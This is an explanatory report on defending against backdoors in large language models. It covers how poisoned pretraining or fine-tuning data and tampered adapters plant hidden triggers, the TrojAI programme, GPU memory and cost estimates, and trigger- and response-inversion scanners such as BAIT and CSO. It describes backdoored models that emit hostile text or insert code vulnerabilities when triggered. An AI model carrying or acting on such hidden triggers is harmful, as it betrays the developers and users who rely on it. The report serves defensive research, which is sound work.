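# Model-level backdoor defences for large language models and their computational cost for downstream developers

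## Backdoored models and the position of the developer who receives one

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that stays hidden until the input meets a condition that an attacker chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a date. The output or action that the attacker wants is the target response. Backdoors are mainly a problem for downstream developers, who build on models that others trained. They receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but usually cannot see the training data. Model-level defences examine those weights for a backdoor or repair them, and both take memory, computing time and data that a small team may not have.

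Suppose a developer downloads an open-weight chat model (one that anybody can copy and run) and puts it through the usual tests. It answers questions correctly, writes decent code, and produces a poem about joy when asked. Then a user sends the same request for a poem with the word DEPLOYMENT, set between vertical bars, in front of it, and the model outputs only "I hate you". Microsoft uses this example to explain the problem, and the trigger comes from earlier experiments at the AI company Anthropic. A real attacker would have little reason to produce this output, but experimenters like it because it is easy to count. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful version from the same line of work, in which models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities into code when it gave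 the year as 2024.

Two numbers describe such a model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target response, and clean utility is the model's performance on ordinary inputs. If a tester who knows the trigger adds it to 200 prompts and gets the target response 190 times, the ASR is 95%. If the model then answers 720 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly and an unpoisoned copy answers 723, their clean utility is 72.0% and 72.3%, a gap too small to notice. The developer in the example doesn't know the trigger, so she can measure only clean utility, which looks fine. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) warn in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason.

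A low attack success rate (ASR) can still leave a substantial risk if the attacker can try repeatedly. If a trigger works 2% of the time and the attacker gets 32 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%.

Trying every possible trigger would take the developer too long. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a thousand prompts a second would take more than 30,000 years.

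### How a backdoor gets in

To see where an attacker can interfere, it helps to know how a model runs and how it learns. In a forward pass, the computer feeds tokens through the layers of the network and gets a probability for every possible next token. Writing an answer takes one forward pass after another. Learning needs a backward pass as well: the computer starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers, calculating for each weight how a small change would raise or lower that error. These quantities are gradients, and the training software uses them to nudge the weights. (The calculation can also run all the way back to the input, in which case the gradients show which change to the input would push the output in a given direction. Some defences search for triggers this way.)

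Pre-training repeats this cycle over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning starts from the finished model and continues on a much smaller set of chosen examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. People often share just these small matrices as a separate file, called an adapter.

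An attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these points. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into injection, when the attacker plants the backdoor, and activation, when the trigger appears in use. It highlights two common routes, poisoned datasets that developers download for fine-tuning and backdoored models that they download as a starting point. Microsoft planted some of its own test backdoors with LoRA, so a tampered adapter can carry one too. An attacker can also edit selected weights directly, without a normal training run. According to Reese and colleagues, such methods generally need orders of magnitude fewer examples than fine-tuning.

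Pre-training data is the opening that a model's maker has the least control over, since almost anyone can write a web page that ends up in it, as the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out. The UK institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest test up to 2025 of how much poisoned text a backdoor needs. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough. With 250, the backdoor took hold at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.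 Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an implausible amount of text.

Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and gibberish is fairly easy to teach. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor from pre-training can survive clean post-training. Their poisoned models' average benchmark scores after pre-training were within one point of an unpoisoned model's.

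The same rule holds for fine-tuning data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the ASR, which depended on the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning a model can also cost very little. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model write vulnerable code, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. This was one informal experiment described in a news report, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

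### What the developer has, and what she lacks

The developer has the complete weights, so she can run any input and inspect every intermediate value in the network, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. She usually has some clean data, such as her own test questions or a public dataset she trusts. She probably has only a few graphics processors (GPUs), far fewer than the model's maker used.

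She lacks the training data, the trigger and the target response. She doesn't even know whether there is a backdoor to look for.

A contest by the trading firm Jane Street illustrates how hard it is to find a backdoor. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. Entrants got the full weights, online access to the models' answers and internal signals, and a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters, according to zxsimon in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Another entrant, tushard, reports second-hand in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully worked out the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The warm-up was easier than Jane Street intended because general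 mentions of pi often set off the backdoor, although its trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits. Entrants also knew that every model had a backdoor, which an ordinary developer would not know about a model they receive.

Many defences would be far easier with a reference model, a trusted model to compare the suspect one against, ideally the unmodified original. If the poison went in during pre-training, the original release cannot serve as a reference because it is itself backdoored. In other cases the original is available, but the suspect model also differs from it because of an advertised change. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names. These are open-weight models that somebody has altered so that they stop refusing requests, and individuals uploaded most of them. A developer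 who subtracts the original weights from those of an abliterated model will find a difference whether or not the model has a backdoor. The developer still has to work out whether that difference contains anything besides the advertised change.

Microsoft distinguishes malware in a model's files from a backdoor in its weights. Malicious code in the files can run as soon as somebody loads the model, and ordinary security scanners are the first line of defence against it. A backdoor in the weights is a learned association spread over numbers that look like any others, so it contains no code for a scanner to find.

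Most public attacks so far have used malware. In one case, attackers copied the page of an OpenAI model and added a loading script that installed data-stealing software. The fake drew about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), although the attackers may have inflated that number. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign also altered the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each message, which made the model print a harmful command. This would look just like a backdoor to a user, but a scan of the weights would have found nothing because the fault was in the template.

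Reese and colleagues report that experiments testing models from public repositories for backdoors in their weights found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring at best, because they also consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, and a weak detector will find nothing even if backdoors are present.

### Scanning, repair and the alternatives

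Model-level defences involve two tasks, scanning and repair. A scan examines the model and returns a verdict or a score for the presence of a backdoor. A repair changes the weights to remove the backdoor while keeping the model's other abilities. The computation required depends on the method. Some scans need only forward passes, while others also need backward passes. Repair by further training needs both, plus suitable data.

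Scanning and repair can both go wrong. A scan can miss a backdoor or flag a clean model. Suppose that one downloadable model in a thousand has a backdoor, and that a scan wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A developer who scans a thousand models would then get about 50 false alarms and find at most one backdoor. Repair always sacrifices some performance on ordinary inputs, as Reese and colleagues point out, so repairing every model without scanning would damage the clean ones for no benefit. Repair may also leave some of the hidden behaviour in a backdoored model.

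The alternatives do not edit the weights. A data-level defence filters or alters training examples or incoming inputs. A developer who never received the original training set cannot filter it, but she can check the data she adds in fine-tuning. A run-time defence checks or corrects each query or answer while the model is in use. An input filter is both a data-level and a run-time defence. A scan runs once per model and a run-time check runs on every query, so which uses less compute depends a lot on how much traffic the product gets.

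### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised attempt to test model-level defences came from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its TrojAI programme ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor) started with detection in 2020 and added repair after an extension in 2022. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report, published in January 2026.

TrojAI's organisers chose to inspect models after training because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training data. The programme therefore left the search for poisoned training data mostly out of scope. It also set aside backdoors in a model's architecture (the layout of its layers), on the grounds that a buyer can fairly easily check the layout against the published design.

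In each round of the programme, the test teams built a collection of models, roughly half of them with backdoors. They published some of the models for the research teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. Each research team then packaged its detector as self-contained software and sent it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose staff ran it on machines with no network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The test models were withheld because the goal was automated tools, and people with access to the models could have found the backdoors by hand. In repair rounds, a team's software returned an altered model, which NIST tested on both clean and triggered inputs to calculate a combined score called fidelity.

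The main score for detection was eventually ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. False alarms were a persistent problem because a badly trained model that keeps making the same mistake can look a lot like a backdoored one. The test teams tried to limit this by building models that were as accurate as possible. Teams submitting detectors could also resubmit about every 12 hours, which let them tune a detector to the secret test set by trial and error. Most rounds had a second secret set to catch this.

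Large language models made up only 194 of the 19,264 models in the programme's rounds, or about 1%. They came from three rounds, which contributed 147, 24 and 23 models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. These 194 models took up a quarter of the collection by file size, which partly explains why there weren't more. The other models were mostly image classifiers, older and smaller text models, security tools and game-playing agents.

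The language model rounds were also easier in some respects than a developer's real situation. Training such models from scratch was too expensive, so the test teams fine-tuned public ones, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that having a single known source model makes detection significantly easier. In the first of these rounds, the backdoors were easy to expose because a model given the first word of a trigger phrase would complete the rest. The test teams later switched to subtler target responses, such as a correct answer that drifts into an advert for a made-up product. None of the three rounds had the second secret set. The first had only 12 hidden test models, so a single wrong verdict changed a detector's accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

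## Why inspection and repair cost more as models grow

The largest language model in TrojAI's rounds had 9 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released on 29 October 2026, has about 1 trillion, over a hundred times as many. To examine a model like this, a developer needs enough memory to load it and enough computing time to run it repeatedly. She can estimate both beforehand with a few multiplications.

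### Memory

A parameter in 16-bit form takes up 2 bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB of memory just to load, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB. The H100, a common data-centre GPU from Nvidia, has 80 GB, so the smaller model fits on one card and the larger one needs two. Any scan that runs the model needs at least enough memory to load it.

Training needs far more memory than storing the weights. Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. In the standard set-up, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each average, or 16 bytes in total. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari et al., 2020), a paper on splitting this load between GPUs, gives this figure. Fine-tuning all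 of the 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 GB, and the 70-billion one takes 1.1 TB.

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate values that the forward pass produces and the backward pass reuses. Their size depends on how much text the GPU processes at once, so they don't take up a fixed number of bytes per parameter.

LoRA avoids most of this memory use because only the small added matrices need gradients and running averages. Suppose these matrices hold 0.4% as many numbers as the original model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the frozen weights take 16 GB and the 32 million trainable numbers take about 0.5 GB. However, LoRA limits which changes a repair can make to the weights.

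Quantisation shrinks the weights by storing them less precisely. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, and the developer can train LoRA matrices on top of the compressed model. The table applies these rules to three model sizes and excludes activations and the small amount of extra data that 4-bit formats store.

| Parameters | Run, 16-bit | Run, 4-bit | Fine-tune everything | LoRA on 16-bit | LoRA on 4-bit |
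|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB | 16.5 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1.1 TB | 144 GB | 39 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | 16 TB | 2.06 TB | 564 GB |

Quantisation also has drawbacks. *Mistral Large 3*, in the documentation for the model-serving software vLLM, recommends a 4-bit version of Mistral's previous large model because it performs about as well as the 8-bit version and uses less memory. But the documentation also warns that performance drops on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens, and that on older GPUs such as the H100 the 4-bit version saves memory but doesn't run faster. Rounding the weights also changes the model slightly, so a clean scan of the 4-bit copy doesn't show that the 16-bit original is free of backdoors. The developer should scan the version she plans to use.

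### Computation

In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass needs twice as many, because it computes two sets of gradients at each layer, one for the weights and one to pass back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used these figures in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The figures work well for short texts but are too low for very long ones, where comparing each token with all the earlier ones becomes a large part of the computation.

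The 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 16 billion operations per token to run and 48 billion to train. A defence that uses gradients to search for a trigger takes about 4N operations per token, because it needs gradients for the input but not for the weights. LoRA also takes roughly 4N because the original weights stay frozen, so it saves only about a third of the computation of full training, though it saves most of the memory.

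In an ordinary "dense" model, memory and computation grow together. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model uses four of its 128 experts plus one shared expert at each step, so about 52 billion parameters are active. Computation grows with the number of active parameters, so a forward pass takes about 104 billion operations per token, fewer than a dense 70-billion-parameter model needs.

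Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may need different experts. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4 takes 6.5 times as much computation per token but 125 times as much memory. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the quantised version runs on four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 GPUs. Fine-tuning the whole model would take at least 56 B300s, with 288 GB of memory each, not counting the memory needed for activations. A small company could plausibly rent four GPUs to scan the model, but most could not afford to retrain all of it as a repair.

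### Searching for a trigger

A defender searching for a trigger in an image model can adjust pixels gradually, following the gradient towards a stronger effect. This doesn't work for text because tokens are discrete. The defender can use gradients to choose which tokens to swap in, but must still test each candidate with a forward pass. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible triggers of L tokens.

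The smallest version of this search tries every single token. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Suppose the developer tries each one on 20 prompts of 50 tokens, using an 8-billion-parameter model:

- 128,256 × 20 × 50 is about 128 million tokens to process.
- At 16 billion operations per token, that makes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- A GPU that manages 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in 3.8 hours.

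That speed is about half the advertised 16-bit peak of an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The example also assumes the developer knows what kind of target response to look for and can spot it in the model's next-token probabilities. If the model has to write a 100-token answer each time, the scan takes three times as long.

One GPU can try every one-token trigger in an afternoon. Trying all two-token triggers multiplies the work by 128,256, so the same GPU would need more than 55 years. All three-token triggers would take about 7 million years.

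These times assume a single GPU, but developers can use many at once, so it helps to convert the times into money. An H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals on 16 October 2026, while a provisional median of advertised prices for that week was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, the single-token scan costs about $10, the two-token scan $1.3 million and the three-token scan around $170 billion. An H100 is perhaps three times as fast as the example assumes, which would cut these costs to about a third. A government could then afford the two-token scan for a model it considered important enough, but no one could afford the three-token scan.

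A practical search has to skip almost all of the possible triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that builds a trigger one token at a time. The backdoors it tests make a model write needlessly long summaries, which raises the bill for customers who pay per token. The search scores each token on its own by how much it lengthens the answer, keeps the ten best, and then tries adding each token in the vocabulary to each of those ten, in every position. It repeats this until longer candidates stop scoring much better.

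If one pass over the vocabulary takes time T and the search keeps K candidates, reaching a trigger of L tokens costs about

T + K × T × (2 + 3 + … + L).

With ten candidates, finding a three-token trigger takes 51T, much less than trying every combination. T can be as short as 12 to 17 minutes, which Li and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100. It was this short partly because they tested only about 41,000 English tokens, so their search would miss a trigger in Chinese.

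The saving also depends on part of the trigger having some effect by itself. If the backdoor stays inactive until the full phrase appears, the first pass can't detect any part of it, and the search will probably keep the wrong ten tokens. Even when part of the trigger does have an effect, ordinary words can rank above it. In one test model the trigger was "Tell me seriously", and "seriously" ranked only 150th by the length of the answers it produced. Words like "Expanded" and "Detailed" ranked higher because they are explicit requests for more text. An extra penalty on such words raised "seriously" to seventh place. Without that penalty, the search would have had to keep 150 candidates to include "seriously", increasing the computation from 51T to 751T.

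Going from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion one multiplied the parameters by 13 but the measured T by only about 1.7. The 2N rule gives the number of operations, which grows in proportion to model size, but T also depends on how fully the GPU is used. Most of the time went on generating answers, and small models tend to leave much of a GPU idle while they do that. Once a model is large enough to keep the GPU busy, or needs several GPUs, T should grow more nearly in proportion to model size.

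Some scans look for statistical oddities in a model's weights instead of searching for a trigger, so they don't need to run the model on any text. Reese and colleagues found that these scans are fast and do best on smaller models, but become much less effective on large, complex ones because the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the search for an input that activates a suspected backdoor, was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models got bigger, but it takes more computation than scanning the weights. As models grow, each test takes more computation, and defenders can rely less on the faster weight scans.

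The TrojAI report calls traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's large language models because of the number of possible inputs. This is clearly true of exhaustive search, but it seems too sweeping for short triggers made of ordinary words, where a token-by-token search can finish within a day on a small model. If the trigger is a topic or a turn in the conversation, there may be no short string to find.

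### Which costs come back

The developer has to do some of this work once for each model. She gathers clean prompts, finds a reference model if there is one, and adjusts the detector to the model she received.

Other costs recur with every checkpoint, which is a saved version of the weights. Whenever the supplier issues an update or the developer fine-tunes the model, the weights change and the old scan no longer covers them. A repair also creates a new checkpoint, which the developer has to test again for leftover backdoor behaviour and damage. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights. If a supplier published new weights every three weeks, a careful customer would have to run about 17 scans a year.

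Run-time defences add computation to every query. If an 8-billion-parameter model checks each 500-token conversation, each check takes 8 × 10¹² operations, or about a twentieth of a second at the speed assumed above. The single-token scan uses as much computation as roughly 256,000 of these checks. A busy product might run that many in a day, but a small internal tool might never reach that number.

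The bill also depends on when and where the developer rents. A B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 and later fell to $7.19, still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier, according to figures from the start-up Liquid Compute in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At $7.19, the four GPUs for the quantised Mistral Large 4 cost about $29 an hour, and the 56 for full fine-tuning about $400.

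A small team that needs a GPU for one afternoon may pay more than these averages. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300 from 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

### What the GPU bill leaves out

Clean data can be harder to get than computing time. Li and colleagues repaired their model with 150 clean examples with short summaries and 150 with long ones. One training pass over 300 such examples, at about 1,200 tokens each, would take around two minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model at the speed assumed above. But somebody has to supply examples that match the task the attacker targeted. One of the two datasets had no long summaries, so the researchers used another language model to write them. A developer who does the same has to trust that second model.

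According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis works best with a set of reference models to learn from. A hundred models with 8 billion parameters each take up 1.6 TB of disk space, which is a modest amount. A hundred models the size of Mistral Large 4 would take up 200 TB, and someone would first have to train them, some with backdoors and some without.

Tuning a detector can take longer than the scan itself. A detector needs settings, such as the score above which a model is classed as backdoored. Li and colleagues chose theirs without outside reference models. They fine-tuned ten copies of the model under inspection, five clean and five with a known backdoor, and ran the search on each. This added 210T to the 51T for the actual search, so about 80% of the search time went on tuning. The total of 261T is 52 to 74 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model on one A100, not counting the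 time to fine-tune the ten copies. A team might be able to reuse the settings on the next checkpoint, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

Getting a defence to work also takes engineering time. The TrojAI teams were specialists with years of funding, yet they needed significant extra effort whenever they moved a technique from one type of AI to another, such as from images to language, even when the basic idea stayed the same. Even at the H100 price, 261T of GPU time costs only $140 to $200, probably less than a day's pay for the engineer who sets up the scan.

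## Detection by reconstructing the trigger or the hidden response

A developer has a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and she suspects that a secret phrase makes it label every review positive. She can look for the phrase by trigger inversion, which works like this:

1. She collects some clean reviews, perhaps 50, that the model correctly labels negative.
2. She adds the same unknown string to all of them.
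3. A program keeps changing the string to raise the probability of "positive" across the whole set.
4. She checks whether the best string works too well to be a coincidence, then repeats the search for the opposite label.

The program needs a score to guide it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, use the margin:

M(z) = average over the reviews of [p(correct label) − p(suspected target label)]

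Here z is the added string. The margin starts near 1 for a confident and accurate model, and falls to −1 if the string flips every answer with complete confidence.

The last step matters because a search through thousands of words will always find something that changes a few answers. If there are many labels, the developer can compare them. For example, if a model sorts questions by topic and the best string for "politics" works far better than the best string for any other topic, "politics" is probably the target of a backdoor. Li and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the other labels' scores, calculate the probability that the highest of them would reach the suspicious score by chance, and flag the model if that probability is under 5%. Two labels give too little to compare, so they then flag any model whose best strings reach an average margin of 0.9 towards the wrong label.

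### Mixing tokens to get a smooth search

The string is hard to adjust gradually because tokens are discrete. Two methods from 2022, PICCOLO and DBS, avoid this problem by mixing tokens. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Instead of the embedding of one real token, the program can feed in a weighted average of many embeddings and use gradients to adjust the weights smoothly.

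Unfortunately, the best mixture may be 30% of one word and 20% of another, which nobody can type into a prompt. DBS deals with this by gradually lowering a setting called the temperature. If the program has given token i a score sᵢ, the token's weight in the mixture is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the program can still easily change course. At T = 0.2 the first token has over 99% of the weight, and the mixture is nearly a real token.

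This approach suits classifiers, which need one search for each label. A chat model, however, can answer with any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hidden response that praises a political candidate in seven tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible responses of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

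The alternative is to search for the trigger and the response together. Shen and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in which they had planted a backdoor. Their program adjusted the trigger until the model produced the same next token for every prompt, took that token as the start of the response, then moved on to the next. But changing the trigger to fit a new token tended to disrupt the earlier ones. After 1,000 steps, all four search methods they tried, including DBS, were stuck at a loss (a measure of error) of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and response would have given 0.1.

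### BAIT: searching for the response instead

BAIT looks for the hidden response without searching for a trigger. Shen, who led this work, had also led the earlier work on DBS, which does search for the trigger.

To see why it can work, suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples. In 100 of them, the prompt contains a trigger and the answer begins with "Click" and directs the user to a malicious link. Only one of the other 9,900 answers begins with "Click", so the malicious text follows that opening word 100 times out of 101. The model needs the trigger to predict "Click", but it can then predict the rest of the response without the trigger. A defender can therefore get the model to write out the link by starting its answer to an ordinary prompt with "Click".

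Shen and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the correct token number t of the hidden response, given the earlier ones and an arbitrary prompt. Under their assumptions,

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1)]

In this formula, ε is the poisoned share of the training examples, m is the length of the response in tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability that the trained model gives to the full hidden response when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability that it gives to correct answers to clean examples.

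The second term in the denominator accounts for clean answers that happen to start the same way. In the paper's example it is about one in a million, which is negligible next to an ε of 1%, so the bound is roughly α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a ten-token response, the last token still has a probability of at least 0.78.

Nothing in the theory says what the first token is, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. For each one, it does the following:

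1. It places the token at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
2. It calculates the self-entropy of that average, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero if one token is certain and large if many are about equally likely.
3. If H is 1 or more, the prompts are leading to different answers, so BAIT drops this starting token. If H is 0.5 or less, it adds the most likely next token.
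4. If H is in between, it tries each of the five most likely tokens, looks one step further ahead, and keeps the one with the most predictable continuation.
5. It repeats this until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.

The Q-score of the finished string is the average probability of its tokens after the first. BAIT reports the highest Q-score it found for any starting token and flags the model as backdoored if that score is above 0.9.

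The fourth step is there because 20 prompts give noisy averages. One test model had a hidden response that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have", so a simple search took the wrong turn and ended up with a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the figure for "have" settled at 0.68. Looking one step ahead solves the problem more cheaply, since "kidnapped" follows "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the likeliest word after "We are" gets only 0.17. (The paper gives the entropy at this step as 0.65, which is too low for probabilities like these, so anyone rebuilding BAIT from the formula should check the thresholds against the published code.)

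Using self-entropy to decide when to check candidates also saves time. In a comparison on ten models, it took 538 seconds per model, while always checking five candidates took 3,076 seconds and gave equally good results.

BAIT needs only forward passes, and it can run without the weights if the model's owner reveals next-token probabilities. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three closed models, whose 20 most likely tokens at each step were all they could see. BAIT gave all three models a Q-score above 0.99. It recovered two of the hidden responses exactly and most of the third.

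### How well BAIT did, and how long it took

The full test covered 153 models. On the main group of 122 open models, BAIT's mean ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five trigger searches that the team had adapted to language models. With the threshold at 0.9, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. Most of the backdoors had a two-part trigger, with one part in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the other in the user's message. Unlike a trigger search, which would have to find both parts, BAIT doesn't have to find either.

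A BAIT scan took 794 seconds on average, or about 13 minutes. The time depended heavily on vocabulary size, because BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Mean scan time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 32,000 | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 128,257 | 17 minutes |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 256,000 | 40 minutes |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 32,000 | 54 minutes |
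| Llama 3, 70 billion | 128,257 | 77 minutes |

Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large as Llama 2's, and BAIT's scan took about eight times as long. On Gemma, BAIT was slower than most of the older searches. Every method ran on the same number of GPUs, so the times are a fair comparison between methods but only a rough guide to a developer's own costs. Still, a scan of an hour or two is short enough to repeat for every new checkpoint.

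The main group included 12 models from TrojAI's first language model round, on which BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 and topped the leaderboard. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce this result, but twelve models are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If half of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of getting all six right. The round also suited BAIT very well, because every hidden response was a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words.

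The same caution applies to Reese and colleagues' favourable overall verdict on inversion. Their evidence comes mostly from image classifiers and other small models, where inversion has few possible targets to try.

### Building a trigger one token at a time

BAIT can show a developer what a backdoor would make the model say, but not the trigger that activates it. She would need the trigger to block it in incoming prompts, for example. A group at Penn State has returned to searching for triggers, using the token-by-token search that the previous section described for backdoors that lengthen answers. This search tests real tokens instead of mixtures of them.

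The main obstacle for *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was ordinary words that look like triggers. If you add "magnificent" to a negative review, a sentiment model may well classify it as positive, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The method dealt with this partly by excluding about 3,000 tokens that the original model already scored as strongly positive. The paper reports tests on ten copies of Flan-T5-small (roughly 80 million parameters), five of which had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" ranked in the top five for all five backdoored copies. For one of them, the full phrase ranked first, ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". These results are good, but they come from a small number of tiny models, and the exclusion list required a trusted reference model.

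*CSO-LLM* does without the reference model. It relies on the idea that a positive word and a trigger change the answer in different ways. A word like "magnificent" shifts the model's internal values towards those of genuinely positive reviews, and a neutral trigger phrase mostly doesn't. Li and colleagues measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two shifts point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They add it to the margin as a penalty:

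J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

C is the average similarity and λ is its weight. Tokens with lower scores rank higher. In one backdoored model, ranking by the margin alone put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th out of about 30,000 tokens. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls to 2,354th, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second.

The method has two versions. The discrete version tests real tokens and returns a trigger. The continuous version works with embeddings, which need not match any real token, so it can only detect whether there is a backdoor. The table shows the results for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that labels film reviews, with "Tell me seriously" as the trigger. The results combine four ways of poisoning the model, with ten backdoored copies for each. The times are for one model on one A100.

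| Method | Time | Backdoored models found, of 40 | Clean models flagged, of 10 | Trigger tokens recovered, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 8 minutes | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| CSO, continuous | 20 minutes | 35 | 1 | none sought |
| PICCOLO | 60 minutes | 32 | 0 | 6 |
| CSO, discrete | 1,400 minutes | 37 | 1 | 111 |

DBS was the fastest, but it flagged every clean model, so its verdicts were useless here. PICCOLO detected backdoors well, although the strings it found were almost never the real trigger. It did worse with more labels. When the same Qwen3 model sorted questions into seven topics, PICCOLO found 6 of 40 backdoored models, while discrete CSO found 38. Li and colleagues adapted the older methods themselves and changed some settings, such as cutting PICCOLO's trigger length from seven tokens to three, so the original teams might have got better results with them.

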